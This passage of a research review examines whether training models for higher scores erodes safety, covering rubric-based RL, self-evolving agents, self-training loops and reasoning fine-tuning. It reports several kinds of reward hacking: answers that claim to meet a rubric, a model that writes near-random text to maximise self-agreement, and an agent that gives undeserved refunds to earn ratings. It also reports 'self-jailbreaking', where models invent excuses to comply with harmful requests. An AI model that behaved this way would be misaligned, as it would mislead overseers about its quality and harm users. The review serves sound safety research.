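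*RARE* replaces a criterion once all eight sampled scripts earn full marks on it. In one case, every script included all the requested elements, so the new criterion checked whether the story's events made causal sense. One script's score fell to zero because it described its ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Of 3,336 such revisions, 80% revealed room for improvement.

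A model can earn full marks without mastering the task. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Some answers had earned marks by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and scores fell when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims. A system that retired the criteria met this way would wrongly treat them as mastered.

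Replacing a criterion also removes the reward for meeting it. Suppose a medical rubric includes "tells the user to seek emergency care". If all eight answers do so, *RARE*'s rule allows the system to replace that criterion, and later training could weaken the behaviour without lowering the score. *RARE* includes a test of whether scripts still met the old criteria after 940 revisions:

| Stage | Groups in which all eight scripts met the old criteria | Individual scripts that met them |
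|---|---|---|
| When the system replaced them | 100% | 100% |
| End of the first pass through the data | 56.0% | 86.6% |
| End of training | 66.3% | 90.4% |

The initial fall overstates the model's decline. The system replaced criteria only when eight scripts in a row had met them, and a new set of eight would often include a failure even if the model hadn't changed. If each script has a 95% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight will meet it only 66% of the time. The later rise suggests that the model was not steadily forgetting the old criteria. But the test included no model that had trained on the old criteria throughout, so it can't show whether replacing them did any harm. The criteria also concerned storytelling, where improving one quality may support another, and safety criteria might not benefit in the same way.

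### Qualities the rubric leaves out

The clearest measurements of qualities that training does not reward come from studies that used a fixed rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with another model grading its answers against a rubric. The trained model's score on the same kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Physicians had also written separate criteria, not used in training, to test whether an answer was appropriate. The model's score on these fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

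The trained model wrote answers four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another reply, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. This makes the answers less safe in practice, since a worried parent might not read that far.

The rubric added up marks for separate criteria, so meeting easy criteria could make up for missing a vital one. Before training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned marks only if it met every criterion in a group, and added conditions that cancelled those marks. A model trained this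 way scored 35.0 on the rubric and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores were better, but its answers were still far less appropriate than the untrained model's.

Other explanations were less well supported. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not make them more appropriate. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the model stopped learning. Training a model to imitate answers from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, made its answers more appropriate. These results suggest that optimisation against the rubric caused the decline, rather than the medical data or further training in general.

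Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern even with a strong judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and asked three leading models to compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

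| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone.

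A weak training judge made the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues took the marks the model had gained since the previous check and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong training judge. They trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

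Both studies support the claim that training for performance can damage qualities the score leaves out, including some that matter for safety. They are not evidence that a rising bar causes the damage, because their rubrics stayed the same throughout. One response is to vary the rubric without making it stricter. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* also regrades the model's answers to unfamiliar questions with a stronger judge from another model family, to check whether the training judge overrates them. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

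Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) provide a rare comparison between a fixed and a changing judge in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on medical conversations, with its responses graded against physicians' criteria. One version used a frozen copy of the original model as its judge, while another used the model itself, so the judge changed with every update. On a harder set of conversations, the score rose from 0.147 before training to 0.446 with the frozen judge and to as much as 0.500 with the changing one. The model's agreement with physicians' grading did not get worse.

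But as the self-graded model's answers grew longer, they became less clear, concise and readable. Ye and colleagues don't report the same measurement for the model graded by the frozen judge, though its answers also grew longer during training. The decline may therefore come from training on the rubric itself rather than from the changing judge.

New criteria can also correct faults that appear during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research assistant whose rubric gained criteria during training while keeping its original ones. When the model began putting irrelevant Python code in its answers, the system added penalties for it, and the code became less common than under a fixed rubric that didn't mention it. The system found such faults by comparing several answers to the same question. This works when only some of the answers share the fault, so it will not reveal flattery if every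 answer flatters the user.

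## Safety over rounds of self-improvement

Self-improving systems do some of the work that people or separate judges do in repeated preference training. A model may set its own training problems, write notes for later attempts, edit its own instructions or grade its own answers. Some of these methods change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Others change only the text that the model reads before it answers, and deleting that text restores the original behaviour. If a system becomes less safe through changes to this text alone, that provides little evidence about rising bars in training, because no training took place.

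### Training on self-made problems

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement. One was Absolute-Zero, in which a single model both sets coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. The model earns reward for correct solutions and for setting problems it can learn from. As it improves, it stops learning from easy problems, so the problems should get harder without a set schedule.

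The researchers tested four models trained this way, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of harmful requests, and gave the two coding models a fourth set asking for malicious code. Safety got worse in all 14 before-and-after comparisons. On the largest set, which has about 21,000 prompts, the share of safe answers fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. One coding model's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and the other's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%.

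Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested their safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety trended downwards throughout, even though the problems the models generated for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

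Before any self-training, these models already gave unsafe answers to between 18% and 45% of requests on the three general sets. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that started out much safer. They refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-improvement. The pattern held for three model families and two training algorithms, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

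Consistency across models does not establish the cause, though, and Shao and colleagues had no control run that trained for as long without selecting for performance. *SEABench* (2026) also criticizes their study for comparing average safety before and after without tracing particular failures to particular changes. *SEABench* tries to trace them, but for agents whose weights stay fixed.

SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, comes closer to training with a rising bar. It examines its recent failures and generates harder tasks as its ability grows. After this training, it completed 55.3% of the unsafe tasks in a safety test, up from 39.5%. A greater ability to complete tasks can't fully explain the increase, because a judge model also rated SEAgent as intending unsafe actions more often in most categories, and SEAgent carried out some harmful instructions that it had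 previously refused.

The change varied widely between categories. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Shao and colleagues did not compare SEAgent with a version trained for as long on tasks of constant difficulty, so the experiment can't show whether the harder tasks caused the fall in safety.

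### Keeping the workflow that scores best

A system can also select for performance without training the model. AFlow searches for better *workflows*, sequences of steps in which a model writes, reviews or chooses between answers. Shao and colleagues started with a workflow in which the model wrote a single answer, ran the search for 20 rounds on coding problems, and kept the highest-scoring workflow. On 160 requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

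The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and used a small output filter to choose one. When the request was malicious, the filter could favour a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. For example, it could choose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to.

Much of the drop could come from having three chances to comply. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts at the same request are not independent, but it suggests that the same workflow would have been about as unsafe if a developer had adopted it for some other reason. An instruction to consider safety when choosing raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

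The score used to choose which workflow to keep measured only coding, so the experiment is a clear example of an acceptance test missing a loss. It does not show that a lower bar would have prevented the loss, because a workflow with a slightly lower coding score might have worked in the same way.

### Learning from notes

The study's largest fall in refusals came from a coding agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent (unrelated to SEAgent) worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then gave its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same 160 malicious requests with and without those summaries in the prompt. The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them.

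The agent refused 159 requests before the first round and 87 after the third. After the third round, its answers to 33 others counted as successful attacks, and the remaining 40 were neither refusals nor successful attacks. When the researchers added to the prompt that the summaries were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%. They didn't test the agent between rounds, so the result cannot show whether each round made it less safe.

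One possible explanation is that any long addition to a prompt distracts a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as using a shopping site or tidying a simulated house, and then faced harmful ones. In all 21 combinations of seven fixed-weight language models and three safety tests, the agents carried out more of the harmful tasks after learning from experience.

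For five of the models, Zhao and colleagues then removed the notes and made the general instructions longer by the same amount. These are the shares of 100 harmful web-browsing tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
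| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the change. The control was slightly flawed, because the longer instructions added clarifications and constraints that could have made the agents more careful. In the simulated house, two of the five models were safer with the longer instructions than with the originals. Notes of the same length that described no actions would have been a better control.

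Zhao and colleagues also had annotators examine cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved a tendency to proceed with the task. Some notes described steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something, while others described general routines for finishing a job. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless on its own.

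Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. In the simulated house, between 18% and 39% of the changed cases, depending on the model, came from notes that fixed the format of the agent's output. In these cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task for a technical reason and now completed it. The agent's handling of harmful requests got worse only in the other cases, though both kinds put users in more danger. A safety test that counts completed harmful tasks does not distinguish between them.

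These experiments show that practice at harmless tasks can weaken safety, which may help explain why Absolute-Zero's harmless coding problems had a similar effect. The experiments did not involve a rising bar, since one of the two memory systems drew its notes from a fixed set of tasks and the other learned from failures as well as successes.

When agents also met 50 harmful tasks and stored notes about refusing them, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. Notes about carrying out harmful tasks made the harmful behaviour worse. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by alternating malicious tasks with related harmless ones. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures as reusable skills, and 15 repeated the harm during harmless tasks in a new session. Since the agents had practised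 on malicious tasks, this is evidence about contaminated experience more than about self-improvement in general.

### Gradual decline, sudden collapse and levelling off

A common worry is that losses too small to notice will compound. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety in each generation. After 50 generations it would retain

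$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

of its original safety, a loss of about 40%. This is arithmetic and not a measurement, and it assumes that every generation loses the same fraction. If that were true, safety would fall almost in a straight line.

Most of the measured curves show safety falling early and then levelling off. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps and had levelled off by step 500. The paper predicts that longer training would weaken safety further, but the flattening curve gives that prediction little support. Zhao and colleagues likewise saw harmful behaviour rise early and then stay high. In their longest run, of more than 800 steps, the share of harmful tasks that the agent carried out rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

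Safety can also decline abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, saving its past interactions and their ratings, and tested it with 10 queries after every 10 rounds. Its behavior was steady up to round 50 but much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, and the customer rated it highly. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries are too few to detect a slow decline, so the evidence for the collapse is stronger than the evidence that the agent was stable before it.

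These differences affect how often a developer needs to test. Occasional tests, if large enough, would reveal a steady decline. But testing the customer service agent once every 50 rounds would have given a good result at round 50 and left the problem undetected for at least the next 40 rounds.

### When traits persist or fade

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on its own outputs rarely strengthens the bad habits it already has. If it tended to, safety would decline in almost any self-training loop. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

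Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples. The traits included sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a general tendency to give harmful advice. Each model then wrote answers or documents to train the next one. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model given the trait.

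In the main experiments, every round restarted from the original model, so only the generated text passed from one round to the next. Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When models learned from documents, traits were amplified in only 12 of 270 trials. When they learned from answers to questions, amplification depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew in one experiment that began with 24 examples, but with 26 examples it nearly disappeared by the sixth round. The growth did not recur in any of ten repetitions of the 24-example run with different random seeds. For sycophancy, growth recurred in five of ten repetitions.

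Because no filter selected these outputs for performance, the experiments resemble the control that the studies of declining safety lack. They suggest that learning from a model's own text is not enough to make a bad trait grow. They are less reassuring about the loss of good traits. If refusing harmful requests is a learned trait, it too could fade as each model imperfectly copies the last. Restarting from the original model would probably protect against this, but only if that model already refuses such requests.

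Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training, using DPO. In each pair of answers, the preferred one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, to simulate users who consistently prefer the newest version. When each round continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and an effusive, mystical tone grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and became extreme in some runs. When each round restarted from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then growth stopped after the second round. Restarting also protected against over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' repeated RLHF experiments.

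Each round started from the previous round's model, and DPO kept the new model close to that starting point. This limited how far the model moved in each round, but not how far it moved in total. A gate that compares each release only with its predecessor has the same limitation.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a moving standard can push a trait steadily in one direction. But Roe and colleagues assumed that the preference always favoured the latest model, and did not test whether a preference for better performance would favour unsafe answers in the same way. They consider sycophancy a likely candidate, because users may like agreeable answers, but did not include it in the preference experiments.

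Amplification usually came with obvious damage. Models that learned by imitation became incoherent as the trait grew, and the most superstitious one ended up writing little except lucky emojis. An ordinary quality test would catch that, but it might miss the damage in models trained with DPO, which often kept high coherence scores while their sentences became very short. All the experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and larger training runs could behave differently.

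### Systems that judge their own progress

Absolute-Zero checks each answer independently by running code. Other systems have no such check and must rely on the model's own judgement. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this for mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

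If 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12 and nine give the correct answer, 15, training rewards only the 20 wrong solutions and makes the error more common. The method still helps on average when the majority is usually right. On two training sets, it matched reinforcement learning that used the true answers.

When the model trained on a third set, of about 17,400 harder problems, its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, its agreement with itself and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. It had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

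In a comparison run, a model trained on the same problems but rewarded for true answers kept improving, so the reward caused the collapse, not the amount of training. Shafayat and colleagues measured correctness, not safety, and their method did not make the standard for accepting an answer stricter. Their result concerns a training loop whose own score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. A developer who used self-agreement to decide whether to accept each new checkpoint would have accepted the collapsed model as the best yet.

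Stopping early preserved most of the gain, but knowing when to stop requires some problems with known answers from outside the loop. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of the same danger for systems that write their own tests. Such systems can favour a revised version that does worse on tests they do not control. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it remains an open question whether a loop with no human input can preserve safety at all.

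Models can also misjudge changes to their own instructions. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, kept the weights of six models fixed and let them edit their *system prompts*, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in conversations of its own design, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. The acceptance bar was the model's judgment that the new prompt was better than the current one, so the bar would rise only if that judgment was correct.

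The models applied this bar very differently. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own and stopped within ten rounds in every run. Stroganov then checked a sample of adopted changes from the runs in which models had orders to improve themselves. For each, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, still using the old prompt, chose the better answer without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places:

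| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's 20 sampled changes came from as late as the 96th version of its prompt, and none made a reliable difference. It had called one revision a "remarkable evolution", though the edit mostly replaced words such as "Enhanced" with words such as "Unbounded". But GPT-4o was also the judge, and all 20 of its verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may be too influenced by position to notice a real difference. An independent judge would help show which explanation is right.

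GPT-5.1 later judged its own changes to be harmful more often than helpful. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers that the old prompts produced. None of the models' 631 notes and explanations mentions that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance, and none sets an error budget for accepting changes.

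Words expressing good values survived the editing. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and GPT-4o still used such words after more than 100 revisions. Stroganov searched the prompts from runs without an assigned goal for terms related to manipulation, deception or power-seeking and found none. However, 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core word groups, which covered honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. A prompt that mentions honesty does not make a model honest, and Stroganov did not test whether the models became more or less safe.

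### Improvement with a limit on drift

*SAHOO* combines self-improvement with explicit safeguards. An 8-billion-parameter model worked on 189 tasks, divided equally among coding, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. In each cycle, the system scored the model's answer, listed any rules it had broken, and prompted the model for a better one. The paper refers to a new model in each cycle, but the procedure it describes uses prompts to revise the answers and does not retrain the model.

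Each task could run for up to 20 cycles. The system stopped early if quality levelled off, if an answer broke all its rules, or if a measure called the Goal Drift Index passed a fixed limit of 0.44. The index compared each answer with the first one instead of the previous one, so small changes could not add up unnoticed. The procedure did not include a rising performance bar.

| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Relative gain |
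|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% |

The system recorded no broken rules in coding or mathematics, where a program can easily check requirements such as valid syntax. It recorded 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 for fabrication and 48 for overconfidence. Average truthfulness scores rose even though some of the revised answers contained fabrications.

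Later improvements came with more drift for the same gain in quality. The ratio of quality gained to drift began near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then stayed about the same. This fits the idea that the easy gains come first and cause little drift. If the model were moving along an increasingly steep frontier between performance and safety, the ratio would keep falling.

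However, the drift index measures how much answers change, not whether the change is harmful. It combines differences in meaning, format, vocabulary and the overall distribution of answers. Correcting a popular myth in the first answer would raise the index, while adding one invented date to an otherwise identical paragraph would barely change it. Higher drift in the later cycles could therefore reflect larger corrections, greater harm or both.

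*SAHOO* also has no run without safeguards, so its results can't show that the safeguards kept drift down, though the paper says that an unmonitored system would probably drift more. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three types of task, well below the limit, partly because the system stopped work on any task that went over 0.44.

The paper is inconsistent about how many tasks *converged*, meaning that their quality stopped changing. It says that 173 of the 189 did, or 91.5%, but elsewhere gives the same count as 27.5% and says that most tasks had not converged after 20 cycles. A summary of the results gives a third figure, 91.0%. The inconsistency affects the paper's recommendation to stop after five to seven cycles because most of the useful improvement has happened by then. If nearly three quarters of the tasks were still changing after 20 cycles, that advice would have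 much less support.

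## Does training for higher task scores weaken safety?

Most of the self-trained models became less safe as their performance improved, but few of the experiments included a comparison run that didn't select for performance. Studies of ordinary training on mathematics and code offer better comparisons.

The worry predates these studies. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The usual explanation, as Yong and Bach (2026) describe it in *Self-Jailbreaking*, is that fine-tuning changes weights that the refusals depend on, so the model forgets part of its safety training. Because this can happen even if nobody selects the examples for quality,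 the 2023 result leaves open whether rewarding higher scores itself weakens safety.

### When rewards should leave safety alone

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* gives a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can leave safety unchanged. It treats the model as first choosing an approach to a prompt and then writing the answer. Each approach has a fixed chance of success, $g$, and a fixed chance of being safe, $s$. Training maximises success minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each approach by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Average safety changes by

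$$\Delta S = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{E[w]}$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with a smooth weight in place of a filter's yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a model uses a careful approach half the time and a careless one the other half, and training gives the careful approach four times the weight, so the shares become 80% and 20%. If careful answers are safe 90% of the time and careless ones 70%, average safety rises from 80% to 86%. If the safety figures are swapped, it falls to 74%. If both approaches are equally safe, it does not change. The paper proves in general that safety does not drift when success and safety are statistically independent.

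When they are not independent, the paper limits the change to at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between the old and new policies. This limit is often too loose to help. The experiments set $\beta$ at 0.001 or less, so the ideal policy would use almost only the approaches most likely to succeed. If those approaches originally had 80% of the probability, the limit would allow the safe share to change by 50 percentage points, even though moving the other 20% can change it by at most 20 points. If they originally had half or less, the limit would allow any change.

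The proof also leaves out the effect that people worry about most, which is that training on some prompts may change a model's responses to others. It derives the best policy for each prompt separately and averages the reward and penalty over the training prompts only. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on equations could change its response to a request for help with a theft, even though no such request appears in training. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

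### Five safety tests

The same paper compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets. Six models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and two others with supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

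The average for reinforcement learning conceals a split. Two of the six runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that was already very unsafe, and their harmful share fell by about 15 points. In each of the other four runs it rose, by an average of 2.4 points according to the paper's own figures. These are the results for six of the eight models on the largest test set, alongside their scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

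| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.6% → 52.6% | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 26.1% → 28.2% | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 14.3% → 17.1% | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 9.9% → 15.7% | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | 81.6 → 93.2 |
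| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | 81.6 → 91.6 |

The rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the same model's results on the four smaller test sets hardly changed.

The models that improved most at mathematics through reinforcement learning were the least safe to begin with, so they had less safety to lose. The "Instruct" models, which had already learned to follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, barely improved on MATH500 with reinforcement learning. The supervised models gained about ten points on MATH500 but lost far more safety. It would be fairer to train models with each method until they reached the same mathematics score, and then compare their safety.

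### Reasoning past a refusal

Yong and Bach got a much more worrying result when they tested nine reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterward, they did so for 60% to 95%. The bar for counting an answer as harmful was low, since a mostly unhelpful answer counted if it contained a single useful detail.

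Some of these models recognised that a request was harmful and then made up a reason to comply, which Yong and Bach call *self-jailbreaking*. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request indicated this. Yong and Bach also did not come across the usual excuses, such as fiction or education, in the 1,000 reasoning examples the model was trained on.

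Forgetting doesn't explain this behaviour well. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But self-jailbreaking appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so the rest must have other causes.

To test whether the excuses caused the compliance, Yong and Bach looked for patterns in the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, s1.1-7B, that track its willingness to comply and how harmful it judges a request to be. When the model wrote an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed each measure by 0.2 or less. Strengthening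 the harmfulness pattern after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to the original 1,000. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before about mathematics and science. Its reasoning still contained excuses for complying in about 37% of its safe responses, but it then refused anyway. At least for this model, better reasoning therefore did not require a loss of safety.

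### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested s1.1-32B, a larger model from the same family, and both found it much less safe than the model it came from. They disagree only about reinforcement learning, on which Yong and Bach have little evidence. Only two of their nine models were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Five had only supervised training, one had both kinds, and the training of another was unknown.

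One of the two, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a *distilled* model, one that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Yong and Bach compared Nemotron with the ordinary chat model from before the distillation, so the safety could have disappeared before reinforcement learning began.

The other was UniReason, which Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, according to their paper *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* That base model had not yet been through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Yong and Bach list UniReason's starting point only as Qwen3. If they compared it with the finished chat model, the difference would partly reflect safety training that UniReason never had. They probably did, because their starting figure is low. The models in their comparison gave harmful answers to under 5% of requests, while smaller Qwen3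 base models in a separate study did so for between 25% and 34%.

Huan and colleagues also offer a reason why reinforcement learning might do less damage. They trained copies of the same base model on the same mathematics questions. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and the other was trained by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Average mathematics scores rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with imitation and to 53.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 with imitation but was 70.0 with GRPO. The GRPO model also changed much less from the original, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already produces, so it may disturb unrelated behavior less than imitating another model's answers does. Huan and colleagues didn't test refusals, but these may survive reinforcement learning for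 the same reason.

The source of the text matters too. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 base model on general tasks with no safety examples. The models learned either from their own reasoning or from that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. In both cases, the researchers kept only text that reached the right answer. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

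| Model size | Trained on its own text | Trained on the stronger model's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| 4 billion | 13.6% | 29.1% |
| 8 billion | 11.6% | 20.4% |

Methods such as ReST and RAFT filter a model's own answers and train the model on the ones that pass. The s1.1 model was trained on text it did not generate, so its large safety losses are a poor guide to how those methods would affect safety.

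*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also used a stricter standard for harm than Yong and Bach did, counting only unambiguous cases. A classifier that wrongly labels incoherent text as harmful could distort either set of results. But the first paper tested its supervised and reinforcement learning models with the same prompts and classifier, so differences between the two papers' tests cannot explain the gap between those models.

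### Teaching safety before later training

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues also tried to make safety harder to lose. Their method adds a stage between *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant. For each of 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, the base model writes a structured document that sets out the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond. It then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model scores the results from 1 to 5, and the base model trains on those that score at least 4.

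A mathematics problem and an attempt to steal a password go through the same template. The researchers hoped that a model which practises thinking about goals and consequences on both would keep doing so when later training covered only ordinary tasks. Their safety results show the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Model size | Base model | After the new stage | After further training without safety examples |
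|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.4% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| 4 billion | 34.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The further training in this table, which was supervised, weakened safety in all three models, though only slightly in the largest. Usefulness is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. It rose sharply in the new stage, from 47.6 to 73.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and then a little more during the supervised training.

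The researchers also ran GRPO on two of the model sizes, using 5,000 prompts. In one version, half the prompts concerned safety and carried safety rewards, while in the other all were ordinary tasks. The 4-billion-parameter base model ended 13.2 points less safe when trained without safety prompts than with them. For the model that had gone through the new stage, the gap was 1.4 points. Usefulness hardly differed between the two versions for either model.

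Those gaps compare the two runs at the end of training, so they do not show that safety fell by 13.2 points during training. The mixed run may have raised safety while the other left it unchanged. Because both runs rewarded performance, the experiment measures the effect of including safety in the reward. A developer who left it out would have ended up with a much less safe model that was barely more useful.

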